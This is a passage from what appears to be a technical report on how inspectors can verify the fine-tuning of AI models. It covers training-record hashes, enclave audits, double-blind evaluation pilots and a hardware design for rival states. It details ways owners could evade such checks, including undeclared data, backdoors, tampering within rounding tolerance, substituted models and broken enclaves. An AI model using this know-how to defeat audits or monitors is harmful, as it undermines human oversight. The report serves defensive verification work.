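H is a hash function, which turns any data into a short fingerprint that changes unpredictably if one bit of the data changes. The d's are the training examples, ∘ joins the fingerprints, and r is a small random number that the trainer picks. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the examples. A forger who changes one example gets a completely different order, so they can't design examples for particular steps.

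Choi and colleagues add a cheap test based on memorisation. Just after training on an example, a model tends to predict it unusually well, so they measure

M(d, W) = average loss on held-out examples − loss on d.

For example, if the held-out loss is 3.2 and the loss on a training example is 2.9, M is 0.3. In experiments on GPT-2 and on Pythia models of up to a billion weights, M generally peaked at the first set of weights saved after the model had seen the data. Checking for this peak on 1% of the examples, and also checking the data order, required about 1.3% of the original training computation. The test detected records that joined two different runs and records with invented weights between real ones.

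The test did not detect undeclared extra data, because the verifier doesn't know which examples to check. Large additions made the weights move unusually far, and re-execution confirmed that something was wrong. A modest addition to a few parts of the run would escape detection. A backdoor, which makes a model misbehave only when its input contains a certain trigger, might also escape, and an owner could use one to make a model fail an inspector's questions.

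The method also doesn't cover reinforcement learning, because the training data don't exist until the run is under way. An inspector would also need the owner to record every attempt and its score. The larger obstacle is that Choi and colleagues let the verifier see the weights, data and code. They suggest that the two sides could run the checks on a cluster that both trust and that has no outside connection.

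### Why honest computers disagree

Re-execution needs a tolerance because computers keep a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum depends on the order of addition. Suppose a machine keeps three digits and adds 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100, each addition gives 100.4, which rounds back to 100. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 100.8, which rounds to 101. Graphics processors split large sums among thousands of parallel threads, and different types of processor split them differently.

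These differences accumulate over a whole run. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, trained the same models on three types of Nvidia processor with the same software, data order and seed, and the weights diverged. *SciCheck* (2026) notes that a few steps from a known starting point are much easier to reproduce, and the remaining differences come only from rounding.

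Srivastava and colleagues remove even those differences by recording how the trainer's machine rounded. The trainer calculates with 64-bit numbers and rounds to 32 bits after each layer. Two machines usually round to the same value, because their results differ only in the last digits. When a result falls close to the midpoint between two 32-bit numbers, one machine may round up and the other down, so the trainer logs which way it rounded and the auditor rounds the same way. With this log, all three types of processor produced identical weights for both GPT-2 and an image model with 23 million weights. The auditor corrected only 20 to 25 roundings per step. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long, and the log for GPT-2 took up about 20 megabytes per step.

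Exact agreement also makes it easy to locate a disputed step. Each side hashes its saved weights, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one is left, forming a Merkle tree. If the two final hashes match, so do all the saved weights. If they differ, the parties work down the tree to the first disagreement, which takes at most eight comparisons for 200 saved steps. A judge then has to repeat only that step to determine whether the owner cheated or was wrongly accused. But the auditor must first repeat the whole run, and Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that for a closed model, only auditors whom the owner trusts with the weights could do so.

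*Verde* (2025) doesn't need a log, because its software library, RepOps, fixes the order of the arithmetic so that different machines get identical results. Several trainers run the same job, and a referee settles any disagreement. The result is reliable as long as at least one trainer is honest, but every trainer needs a copy of the model, so the method doesn't suit secret weights either.

Exact replay has since become practical for much larger jobs. *OPEN-1B* (2026) fixed the order of every operation in a training run so that an auditor can replay a whole cluster's work on one device and match every bit. On one machine in the cluster, hashing reduced the speed by about 5%, from 42,100 to 40,000 tokens per second, not counting any slowdown from fixing the order. *ReplayAudit* (2026), which deals with outsourced fine-tuning, reports that all 2,100 steps it replayed on models of 7 to 14 billion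 weights matched exactly.

### Auditing a model that the inspector can't see

*Trusting What You Cannot See* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents AFTUNE, a system designed for a situation very close to an inspection. A client supplies the training data and settings, a provider runs the job, and the client never gets the weights.

AFTUNE divides the run into blocks, each covering a few layers of the model over a few training steps, for example four layers over eight steps. At every step, the provider saves the activations passed forwards and the gradients passed backwards between neighbouring groups of layers. It also saves the weights and the optimiser's state at the start and end of each group of steps, or less often to save space. Anyone with the values at a block's boundaries can recompute everything inside it.

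The provider keeps the values and sends the client only their hashes. Each hash serves as a commitment, a short fingerprint that binds the provider to the data without revealing it. When the job is over, the client chooses some blocks to check. The checking takes place on the provider's premises in an enclave, a hardware-isolated environment whose contents the machine's operator is not supposed to be able to read. For each block, the enclave does the following:

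1. It loads the starting weights and the inputs, and checks them against the hashes.
2. It runs the layers forwards and compares the outputs with the recorded ones.
3. It runs them backwards and compares the gradients.
4. It applies the optimiser and compares the new weights.

The client learns only whether the block passed. An owner in the provider's position would want to examine the enclave's program beforehand to make sure it reveals nothing else.

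The hashes are useful even though the provider calculates them itself, because neighbouring blocks share boundaries. The output of one group of layers is the input to the next, and the weights at the end of one group of steps are the starting weights for the following group. A provider who falsifies a value must therefore either falsify the neighbouring blocks too or leave a block whose inputs don't produce its outputs. The chain ends at the client's own examples and a hash of the base model that the provider published before the contract, neither of which the provider can change afterwards.

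The client should choose the blocks only after receiving all the hashes. If the client starts checking during the run, the provider may learn from the enclave's activity which blocks the client tends to choose, and cheat in the others.

Jin and colleagues tested AFTUNE on jobs with 2,048 examples, split into 128 steps of 16 examples each. The table gives their results for language models, using blocks of four layers by eight steps. SGD is the plain gradient step, and AdamW is a version of Adam.

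| Model and training | Time without recording | Time with recording | Added time | Storage | Time to check one block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, adapter | 45 s | 53 s | 16% | 115 GB | 34 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights, SGD | 63 s | 76 s | 21% | 146 GB | 48 s |
| Llama-3.1-8B, all weights, AdamW | About 86 s | 115 s | 33% | 207 GB | 83 s |
| Qwen3-14B, adapter | 80 s | 90 s | 13% | 151 GB | 41 s |
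| Qwen3-14B, all weights, SGD | 115 s | 135 s | 17% | 206 GB | 78 s |

Recording adds little overhead, especially for adapters, but checking is slow because the enclave runs on an ordinary processor with 16 gigabytes of protected memory. The SGD run on Llama lasted 76 seconds and has roughly 140 blocks. Checking seven of them would take about six minutes, and checking them all nearly two hours. Several enclaves could share the work. The largest language model in the study had 14 billion weights, so the storage needed for a leading company's model could be far greater.

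### How many steps to recompute

Suppose a job has N steps, the owner falsifies k of them, and the inspector has n chosen at random for recomputation. If recomputing a false step always exposes it, the probability of catching the owner is

P = 1 − C(N − k, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. With 200 steps, 20 of them false, and 10 recomputed, the probability that every recomputed step is honest is (180/200) × (179/199) × … × (171/191), or about 34%. The inspector therefore catches the owner with a probability of 66%. If only one step is false, the probability is 10/200, or 5%.

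| False steps out of 200 | 10 recomputed | 27 recomputed | 50 recomputed | 100 recomputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 14% | 25% | 50% |
| 5 | 23% | 52% | 77% | 97% |
| 20 | 66% | 95% | 99.8% | Over 99.9% |

Even a few random checks strongly deter an owner who wants to save computing time, because that owner has to skip many steps. But an owner who wants to hide a capability may need only one false step, such as resetting the adapter to its starting values near the end of the job, and random checks would probably miss it. The reset would undo all the earlier training at once, so it would show up as an unusually large change in the weights. The inspector should therefore have the enclave measure the changes between saved weights and recompute the largest ones, as well as a random selection. For a job of only 200 steps, the two sides might agree to recompute everything.

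*ReplayAudit* tested a mixture of checks on a 100-step adapter job with Qwen2.5-7B that contained three planted faults: a false loss, a false report of an update's size and a skipped update. The verifier had checked eight targets when it rejected a step and stopped. To check them, it had replayed 34 steps, because the owner had saved the weights only every five steps and each replay had to start from a saved point. This took 145 seconds, compared with 363 for the training. Reported losses and update sizes can help an inspector decide which steps to check, but in a longer run they pointed to altered learning rates more consistently than to skipped updates.

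Jin and colleagues calculated detection rates for several kinds of cheating on Llama-3.1-8B, again with blocks of four layers by eight steps.

| What the provider does | Blocks checked | How the client chooses them | Probability of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skips half the steps | 5% | At random | 99% |
| Skips a quarter of the steps | 5% | At random | 87% |
| Replaces 10% of the examples | 20% | At random | 36% |
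| Replaces 10% of the examples | 10% | Only those that receive examples | 98% |
| Replaces every layer during one step | 20% | At random | 87% |
| Alters 10% of the weights during one step | 50% | At random | 50% |

Choosing the right blocks can help more than checking more of them. Replaced examples must enter the model through its first layers, which can happen in only 16 blocks. The 10% in the fourth row appears to be a share of all blocks, which is enough to check about 14 of those 16. A small change to the weights is much harder to find because it may affect only one block, anywhere in the grid.

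These figures assume that a check always exposes a false block. If it does so only with probability d, and a fraction α of the blocks are false, the chance of detection after n checks is about 1 − (1 − αd)^n. *IMMACULATE* (2026), an auditing method for language-model services, gives the example of a check that detects 1% of false answers when 10% of the answers are false. An auditor would need about 3,000 checks for a 95% chance of catching the provider, compared with 29 if the check never missed a false answer. A service with billions of requests has enough answers for 3,000 checks, but an inspection with 300 test tasks doesn't.

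### Cheating within the tolerance

AFTUNE compares recomputed values within a tolerance, because the enclave's processor and the training hardware round differently. Harmful changes could go undetected if they were small enough to fit within that tolerance, so Jin and colleagues searched for the smallest changes that would let a provider do harm. For training, they found that planting a backdoor or forcing wrong answers required changes to the weights that were orders of magnitude larger than the rounding errors, even in bfloat16, a 16-bit number format common in AI training.

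The test answers were more vulnerable to tampering. AFTUNE can also record how a model answers a question, in case the scores come from an untrained copy. The enclave checks that the weights used for an answer have the same hash as those at the end of training. In bfloat16, though, the rounding errors were large enough to hide small changes to the activations that would turn a right answer into a wrong one. With 32-bit numbers, the errors were 1,000 to 10,000 times smaller, and the attack exceeded the tolerance.

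Jin and colleagues add that a commercial provider would rarely have time to work out such changes, since its customers expect quick replies. An inspector can't rely on this, because an owner who runs a whole test before returning any results could spend hours on each answer. The inspector should insist on 32-bit numbers for the test, even if the training used 16-bit ones.

AFTUNE also depends on the enclave being secure. If the owner can break into it or forge its reports, the checks prove nothing. Jin and colleagues exclude such attacks from their analysis. They tested only supervised training, so reinforcement learning would need further work here too.

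### Zero-knowledge proofs

In principle, cryptography could replace both the enclave and the sampling. With a zero-knowledge proof, the owner could convince the inspector that every step was correct without revealing the weights. The difficulty is the amount of computation needed to produce the proof. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 22 minutes to prove one training step on 16 images, for a model of only 10 million weights. *VeriLoRA* (2025) extended such proofs to adapters on language models, where training changes far fewer weights. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports about 17 seconds per step for a rank-8 adapter and 31 seconds for rank 16, while checking the proof of a step took under 8 milliseconds on a laptop. Proving 200 steps at rank 16 would then take about an hour and three-quarters, which would be acceptable for an inspection. These figures need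 independent confirmation, though, because Jin and colleagues cite up to 15 extra minutes to prove a single output token from a 13-billion-weight model, without any training.

### Making sure it is the right model

Recomputation and zero-knowledge proofs both start from a hash of the base model, and the owner supplies that hash, so neither can show that the owner trained the right model. Jin and colleagues have the provider publish the hash before any contract exists, so that the provider can't prepare a special model for one client. This works reasonably well for a commercial service. But an owner who expects inspections could publish the hash of a weaker model and train that model honestly for every inspector, while its staff and customers use a stronger one.

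The inspector therefore has to connect the hash to the model that the owner actually uses. If the model is sold publicly, the inspector could send questions through ordinary accounts that the owner can't link to it. The owner would commit to a record of every answer, and the enclave would later recompute the answers to the inspector's questions from the committed weights. An answer from a different model would fail the check. In Jin and colleagues' tests, recording answers slowed the two language models by 4 to 15% and took roughly 1 to 4 megabytes per request. The owner would have to record every request because it wouldn't know which ones came from the inspector, but it could delete the records after a short period.

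SVIP, an earlier method that Jin and colleagues describe, has the provider return some of the model's internal activity and uses specially designed tasks to recognise the model. A rival's inspector should not receive such data, so the enclave would have to do the comparison. None of this works for an unreleased model that only the owner's staff can use. The inspector would then need evidence from the hardware showing which weights the company's internal machines load. The owner must also commit to a new hash whenever it updates the model, or the inspection will soon apply to a model that nobody uses.

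As a simple check on the result, the inspector adds invented facts, such as made-up names and birth years, to the training examples and asks about them after the job. A system called vTune does something similar with backdoors. Suppose the inspector plants 20 facts and asks a four-option question about each. A model that never saw them would have only about a four-in-a-million chance of guessing 15 or more correctly, so a high score is good evidence that the model giving the answers had learned from the inspector's data.

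The planted facts should look like the rest of the data, because the owner can read the examples and might otherwise pick out the facts and train an untouched copy on those alone. The facts can't show which model learned them. An owner could train a weaker model on the full set of examples and use it to answer every question, so the inspector still needs the hash. According to Jin and colleagues, vTune catches only providers who skip the fine-tuning entirely. An inspector might do somewhat better by spreading the facts across the job. If the model knew the facts from the first 100 steps but none from the last 100, the owner may have stopped early.

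A low score is harder to interpret, because a short job with a small learning rate may not teach a model 20 new facts even if the owner is honest. The inspector can first test the job on an open-weight model, repeating each fact until that model reliably learns it. The hidden model may still learn more slowly, so a low score is a reason to recompute more of the run before accusing the owner.

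## Sealed hardware: the pilots of 2024 and 2026, and a design for rival states

AFTUNE, the auditing system for outsourced training, runs its checks in an enclave and assumes that the owner can't break into it. If that assumption holds, the two sides could run the whole fine-tuning job in an enclave. The owner would supply the weights, the inspector would supply the examples and test questions, and neither would see the other's contribution. Several groups have piloted this arrangement for ordinary tests, but none of the pilots trained the model.

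### How an enclave proves what it ran

An enclave encrypts its data whenever it leaves the processor, using a key that no software can read. The person who runs the machine can start or stop the enclave but should see only encrypted data. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains that early enclaves had little memory and ran only purpose-built software. Newer ones from AMD and Intel hold a whole virtual machine, and NVIDIA's H100 extended the protection to graphics processors.

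Encryption alone doesn't tell an outsider which program is running. The chip therefore hashes each piece of software as it starts, and keeps a running value m:

m_new = H(m_old ∘ H(c))

Here c is the next piece of software, H is a hash function and ∘ joins two values. If anyone changes a component or the loading order, the final value changes. The chip signs this value with a key built in by the manufacturer, and the signed statement is called an attestation. An inspector who has the program's source code can work out the expected value, compare it with the signed one and check the signature against the manufacturer's certificate. The attestation also includes a random number from the inspector, so the owner can't reuse an old attestation.

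Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, turned this into a procedure for safety tests. With small changes, it would cover a fine-tuning job:

1. The agreed program starts in an enclave and creates a pair of encryption keys. It keeps the private key and includes the public one in the attestation.
2. The owner checks the attestation, encrypts the weights so that only this enclave can open them, and sends them.
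3. The inspector does the same with the training examples and the test questions.
4. The program hashes everything it has received, trains the model and grades its answers.
5. The program releases the score with a signed statement that ties it to the hashes of the model, the program and the data.

This would let the inspector keep its examples private from the owner, which a Tinker-style interface does not. The owner couldn't check those examples for hidden tricks, but a badly trained adapter does no harm if the enclave deletes it after the test.

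An attestation covers only what is measured. Gloria Z reports that when the security firm Trail of Bits audited WhatsApp's enclaves, it stressed the danger of settings that affect a program but are left out of the measurement. If the learning rate were such a setting, an owner could cut it to a tenth and still get a valid attestation. The signed statement should therefore include the full job description.

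Schnabl and colleagues also partly address whether the owner submitted the right model. When a customer uses the model, a second enclave loads the weights only if their hash matches the tested model's, and each reply comes with a signed link to the test result. This works if the owner serves its model from enclaves, including to its own staff.

### A stand-in model, then a real one

In 2024, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, tried an enclave with staff from Anthropic and the UK institute. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the test, which was deliberately tiny. It used GPT-2, an old public model, in place of Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset in place of the institute's questions. The enclave ran on Microsoft's cloud and combined an AMD processor with an NVIDIA H100.

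Each side first published a fake version of its asset in the same format as the real one. A researcher wrote the test program using the fakes, and both organisations read and signed it. The enclave then received the real files, ran the program, sent the result to the researcher and shut down. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everyone on one call. Moving the files and running the program took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that time.

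So getting people to agree took most of the time. An inspector who wanted to change the loss or the learning rate after each result would need a new approval every time, and ten changes at that pace would take about four and a half hours. The two sides could avoid this by approving a range of settings at the start. The researcher could also see the model's architecture during the test, which the owner of a secret model would not accept.

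Google DeepMind ran the first such test with a secret model and secret questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced it on 27 August. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* identifies the model as Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, one of Google's smaller models. AVERI, a non-profit that works on audits of AI companies, tested it first, and Singapore's AI safety institute tested it next.

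*Double Blind Evals* (2026) gives the technical details of AVERI's test. Google loaded the weights into an enclave with a single H100. The prompts came from the reserve set of AILuminate, a safety benchmark by the industry consortium MLCommons, and no model had processed them before. They covered subjects such as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and self-harm. AVERI encrypted the prompts, decrypted the model's answers and graded them itself.

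The pilot protected the questions better than an ordinary test through a commercial interface does, since Google could see neither the prompts nor the answers. However, AVERI's staff received the answers in full, and Google could not check what they took away. This hardly matters for a small model already on sale, but it is a serious gap for a model that a rival company wants to copy, because an inspector from that company could collect answers for distillation.

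Google also owned both the model and the cloud on which the test ran. The evaluators didn't have to trust Google's software administrators, but they had to trust that nobody at the company had tampered with the hardware.

### Reading the inside of a 744-billion-weight model

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has proposed a system that would give evaluators more than a model's answers. McCann-Sayles and Verma (2026) describe it in *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights*, and their company, Tinfoil, supplied the enclaves. An evaluator could record the model's internal activity, alter it, see which specialised parts of the model handle each token, and calculate input gradients, which show how the output would change if the input changed slightly.

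A design that calculates input gradients is already close to one that can train an adapter, because both require the server to pass an error signal backwards through all the layers. To train the adapter, the server would then need only the gradients for the adapter's own weights and a program to apply them. Raw gradients can reveal weights, so they would have to stay in the enclave.

So far, the published measurements cover only part of the design. Pour Demain ran GLM-5.1, which has about 744 billion weights, on eight H200 processors while a tool called vllm-lens copied out its internal activity. McCann-Sayles and Verma put the enclave's overhead at 33 to 38%. Their detailed results give 33.4% for GLM-5.1, and the 38.3% figure seems to be for another model, which was also used for the times in this table.

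| How the model runs | Without enclave | With enclave | Added time | Added time for GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal generation | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| One operation at a time, no tool | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | – |
| One operation at a time, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The tool itself adds little delay. Normally, the main processor records the long series of operations for one token and has the graphics processor replay it with a single instruction. A replay would skip the tool's code, so vllm-lens turns replay off, and the main processor must send each operation separately. The graphics processor calculates at full speed in an enclave, but every message between the two processors has to be encrypted, and each token now requires hundreds of them.

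The percentages compare runs with and without an enclave. The full arrangement took almost five times as long as normal generation outside an enclave, mostly because it lost the shortcut. McCann-Sayles and Verma expect that a better tool could keep the shortcut for the layers nobody is reading. Even a fivefold slowdown would be tolerable for a test of a few hundred tasks.

### These pilots sealed inference, not training

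None of the pilots updated a weight, and neither did the prototype that Schnabl and colleagues built.

| Test | Model | Enclave hardware | What the model did | Weights updated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMined, Anthropic and UK institute | GPT-2 | NVIDIA H100 | Processed five rows of biology data | No |
| Schnabl and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | Ordinary processor | Answered 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks | No |
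| Google DeepMind and partners | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | One NVIDIA H100 | Answered unreleased prompts | No |
| Pour Demain | GLM-5.1 | Eight NVIDIA H200s | Generated text while a tool recorded its activity | No |

The prototype of Schnabl and colleagues produced 1.84 tokens per second, compared with 202 for the same model on an unprotected graphics processor. At those rates, a test with 1.5 million tokens of answers would take nine days in the enclave and two hours outside it. The hardware has improved quickly since then. In 2025, Schnabl and colleagues wrote that protected graphics processors could not yet work together, but a year later Pour Demain used eight at once.

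The pilots show that a large model can answer questions inside an enclave at an acceptable speed, but not that an inspector can train one there. Schnabl and colleagues' procedure comes closest. It has an optional step that rounds a model's weights to fewer digits inside an enclave and signs a statement linking the hash of the original weights to the hash of the rounded ones. They mention that fine-tuning could replace the rounding, but leave that for later.

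Tinfoil (2026) reports that it and Workshop Labs, a company that offers private post-training, measured the overhead of using enclaves to post-train Kimi K2-Thinking. This claim of sealed training needs independent confirmation because Tinfoil sells enclave hosting. Kimi's weights are public, so the enclave had only the training data to protect. AFTUNE used its enclave only for checking, not for training.

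Training needs more memory than answering questions does. Eight H200s together have 1,128 gigabytes. GLM-5.1 takes up 744 gigabytes at one byte per weight, which leaves 384. A common setup for training with Adam stores 16 bytes for each weight being trained: a low-precision copy, a high-precision copy, the gradient and two running averages. Training all the weights would therefore take about 11,900 gigabytes, or 85 H200s. An adapter with 0.5% as many weights as the model would need only about 60 gigabytes.

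The server also has to keep results from the forward pass for use in the backward pass. For a model with 80 layers and a width of 8,192, saving just the input to each layer for 16 examples of 2,000 tokens takes about 42 gigabytes, so a short adapter job could fit on the machines that Pour Demain used. If the owner saved space by moving some of these data to the main processor's memory, the data would have to cross the slow encrypted link in both directions at every step.

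Saving a training job's progress creates a security problem. Schnabl and colleagues start each user session in a fresh enclave with empty memory, so nothing carries over. But a training job that is interrupted can only resume if the enclave has saved its progress, as an encrypted copy of the adapter on the owner's disks. The owner can't read the copy but could hand back an older one, which would undo part of the training unnoticed. To prevent this, the enclave could number each copy and have the inspector keep the latest number and hash.

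Trask and colleagues warn that larger clusters add another risk, because the timing of messages between many graphics processors could reveal proprietary information about a model even if the messages are encrypted.

### Egress control: deciding what may leave

An enclave keeps its contents secret only if the program inside doesn't send them out. Egress control means the rules and filters that determine what may leave, in what form and how often. *Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations* proposes an egress-control pipeline, along with a standard interface that gives evaluators readings from inside a model but not its raw weights. It describes the enclave hardware as ready for use, but the interface still has to be built and tested.

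For a short fine-tuning job, the list of permitted outputs could be very short:

- one of four labels for each of 300 test tasks (75 bytes)
- the loss at each of 200 steps, at two bytes each (400 bytes)
- hashes of the final adapter and of the log (64 bytes).

That is 539 bytes, plus a signature. Even if someone filled every byte with stolen weights, copying GLM-5.1 would take over a billion jobs.

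Even a small output can leak valuable information. A dishonest inspector could write a program that reports the model's number of layers instead of a loss. The owner must therefore read the program before it runs, as both sides did in OpenMined's test. The timing of a result can also carry information, so the enclave should release everything at a fixed time.

If an AI model grades free-form answers inside the enclave, text in those answers may manipulate it. *Agentic Witnessing*, a recent proposal, limits such a grader to four replies: true, false, unsure or error. This stops the grader from repeating secrets in an explanation, but doesn't make its verdict more accurate.

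### When the owner holds the machine

Engineers designed enclaves mainly to keep out software, such as a cloud company's administrative tools. They assumed that locked doors and cameras would keep people from opening the server's case. In 2025, academic researchers showed how much enclaves depend on this physical security. They put a small circuit between a server's processor and its memory chips and used it to observe or alter the encrypted traffic.

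Some of these attacks work because the same value in the same place always encrypts to the same scrambled text. An attacker can't read the value but can tell when it recurs, and can work out a secret key bit by bit by watching a known program handle it. Another attack from that year, which Schnabl and colleagues cite, relies on memory aliasing, in which two addresses that look separate lead to the same physical memory.

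Gloria Z points out that anyone with the chip's signing key can produce valid attestations for any program, without having the chip. An owner with the key could train a weaker model on an ordinary server, write down a low score and sign it as if the agreed job had run.

This is why an inspection is hardest to secure when the owner holds the machine. In a commercial cloud, the operator is usually a third company that would lose customers if it were caught tampering. In an inspection on the owner's hardware, the enclave has to protect the inspector's questions and the result from the owner, who can open the machine and practise on identical ones for as long as it likes. Moving the machine to the inspector's premises would only reverse the problem, because the inspector could then try to extract the owner's weights.

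A neutral host would help if the two sides could find one, but they would still depend on the chip's manufacturer. AMD, Intel and NVIDIA create the keys for their own chips, and all three are American. Gloria Z thinks a treaty probably couldn't rely only on manufacturers from one country, and lists the origin of the keys as a problem with no settled solution.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on enclaves from several manufacturers. A forger would then have to break every enclave to fake the result. But the weights and the questions would be easier to steal, because each enclave holds a copy of both and a thief would need to break only one.

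### MIRI's design: no chip that both sides must trust

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that studies international limits on advanced AI, has a design that does not need a shared trusted chip. Cankaya's working draft, *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, describes the design and asks experts to find mistakes. The design assumes that the owner and the inspector are rival states with the best hackers in the world.

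Cankaya doubts that such states will ever agree on a complex chip. Researchers have hidden a malicious change in a chip by altering only the chemical treatment of the silicon, and even an electron microscope can hardly detect it. Specialists in nuclear arms control have spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides would trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple chips.

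In this design, each side trusts only its own devices, and the most complicated parts they share are optical. One is a splitter made of fused glass fibres, which copies a light signal to two places. Another is a data diode, which lets light through in only one direction. Inspectors from both sides can check in a laboratory that such parts contain no electronics.

The system first collects evidence. The owner's computers form a closed group whose only outside connection runs through a network tap, a device that copies the traffic. The tap hashes the traffic and sends only the hashes to the inspector, while the owner keeps the data. A splitter gives the owner a copy of everything the tap sends, so the owner can recompute the hashes and confirm that the tap sends nothing else.

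The tap might still hide a message in the timing or colour of its light. The owner therefore converts the signal to electricity and sends it out again as fresh light at a time the owner chooses. Another splitter returns a copy to the tap, which checks that the owner forwarded the hashes unchanged.

The evidence is examined later in a sealed room in the owner's building. The room has no outside network connection and holds at least three small clusters, one trusted by the owner, one by the inspector and one by a third party, each from a different supply chain. The inspector picks some of the hashes, and the owner must supply the matching data. All the clusters repeat the computation, and a result leaves the room only if their outputs match.

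Powerful processors are too complex for a state to trust, even when they are its own, so each cluster has two parts. A small, simple device holds the owner's recorded result and sends only the inputs to a fast commercial processor, so a processor that has been tampered with can't just copy the result.

This arrangement avoids the weakness of using several enclaves. One compromised cluster can't send out the weights, because its output would differ from that of the other two and nothing would leave. It could still be made to fail as a signal, which would leak one bit each time. Cankaya suggests that the parties investigate once the number of failures reaches a set limit.

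The design doesn't have to make cheating impossible. It relies on the fact that a state which wants to stay in the agreement can't afford to be caught, so cheating is worthwhile only if

gain > probability of detection × cost of being caught.

### A short fine-tuning job under this design

Cankaya mainly describes how to check a model's answers. Training is harder to monitor, because a large run spreads over many machines that constantly exchange huge amounts of data. The closed group might have to include the whole cluster, or the taps would have to cover the cluster's fastest internal links. A short adapter job largely avoids this problem. If GLM-5.1 fits on eight processors, the job can stay within a closed group of a few hundred, the size Cankaya considers practical for ordinary use.

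Suppose the two sides agree on 200 steps of adapter training, followed by a test with 300 tasks.

1. **Clearing the machines.** The inspector fills their memory with random data and asks for pieces of it at unpredictable moments, to make sure that no other model is stored there. Cankaya estimates tens of minutes for the working memory and hours for the disks.
2. **Loading.** The weights enter through the tap, which records their hashes. The inspector sends the examples and the test questions only afterwards, so the owner can't choose a model to suit them.
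3. **Training.** The owner runs the job and saves the adapter and the optimiser's state every few steps. The copies leave through the tap, which puts their hashes on record. The owner also notes the type of processor, the software versions, the batch sizes and the way the work was divided, because all of these affect rounding.
4. **Choosing.** The inspector names the steps and test answers to be checked, and could reasonably name them all.
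5. **Recomputing.** The owner's data go into the sealed room, where the three clusters repeat the work and grade the answers.
6. **Release.** If the clusters agree, the score leaves through the filtered link, and both sides get the same copy.

If the owner can't supply data that match a hash, it fails the inspection. A result that the clusters can't reproduce is more ambiguous, because it could come from cheating, a wrong note about the software or a technical fault. The parties need to agree beforehand on how to tell these apart.

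Unlike Google's pilot, this procedure reveals the questions to the owner, who keeps a readable copy of everything that passes the tap. The inspector could use each question only once and would need new ones for the next model, which is a real drawback for a state with a small stock of questions about weapons.

For so short a job, the parties could also skip the original run. If the clusters are going to repeat all 200 steps anyway, the owner could put the weights in the sealed room and have the job run only there, three times in parallel. This would take no more computing than checking every step. The taps would then be needed only to show that the weights in the room are the ones the owner's data centre uses.

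### What remains unbuilt

Companies already sell network taps to stock exchanges and telephone companies, and hashing fast traffic is mostly a solved problem, but the version of this hardware that rival states would need does not exist yet. According to Cankaya, nobody has built a fixed-circuit version of the filter that removes hidden messages from network traffic, and the most advanced version so far is a reprogrammed commercial switch. Engineers still have to test whether simple splitters work on the fastest links, and how to install and power the taps without creating a new vulnerability.

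The memory check is at an early stage too. It relies on a machine responding faster when the data are in its own memory than when it has to fetch them from a neighbouring machine. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has demonstrated that an outside probe can tell two servers apart this way.

Recomputation across different chips is the most important part of the design for fine-tuning. The three clusters must produce identical results, although their chips come from different manufacturers and round numbers differently. Cankaya has written software that reproduces a graphics processor's rounding on other hardware, but it is a slow proof of concept and covers only answers from a model with 4 billion weights. The parties would need software that also covers the backward pass and the optimiser, on a model perhaps a hundred times larger.

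The sealed room poses the greatest danger to the owner, because it holds the weights alongside a cluster that the inspector trusts and may have built. Cankaya accepts some leakage from the owner's ordinary machines, where the aim is to stop hidden work, but almost none from this room. The room might be as small as three racks of servers, which would make it easier to guard than a data centre. Nobody has yet tested the protection by attacking a complete room.

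Even a working system would cover only the machines behind the taps. In Gloria Z's rough calculation, 1% of a data centre with 10,000 processors would need about 100 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, the strict threshold in a treaty proposed by MIRI. An owner could pass every inspection while training another model on undeclared machines.

Some of this work can start without a treaty or any secret weights. Verde's software library already gives identical results on several types of NVIDIA processor. Three organisations could use it to run the same 200-step job on an open-weight model and compare the hashes. They could then repeat the test after replacing one of the machines with one that uses another manufacturer's chip.

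## What access outside assessors have in late 2026, and the dispute over more

Secure hardware for a fine-tuning test is useful only if the model's owner lets outsiders train it. The closest existing arrangements are embedded assessments, in which an outside organisation sends staff to work inside an AI company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four on 16 November 2026. The assessors are METR; Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers; Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory; and Goodfire, a company that analyses what happens inside models. The published terms do not clearly allow any of the four to direct a model's training.

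### What each assessor may do at OpenAI

OpenAI's general promise, quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, is to give assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation needs. These can include source code, training data and checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved during training. The descriptions of the individual assessments are narrower than that promise. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes most of them in his newsletter, thezvi, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out Transluce's terms in detail.

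| Assessor | What it studies | Models and checkpoints | Computing time | Power to direct training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developer | Selected public and unreleased models, and training checkpoints | OpenAI supplies what the tests need | None mentioned |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Answers from relevant checkpoints | Within agreed resources | "Elicitation experiments", with no method named |
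| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | A handful of models, at least one of them internal | OpenAI pays | None mentioned |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models | "Deep access" to internal models | Not stated | Helps to monitor and debug training runs |

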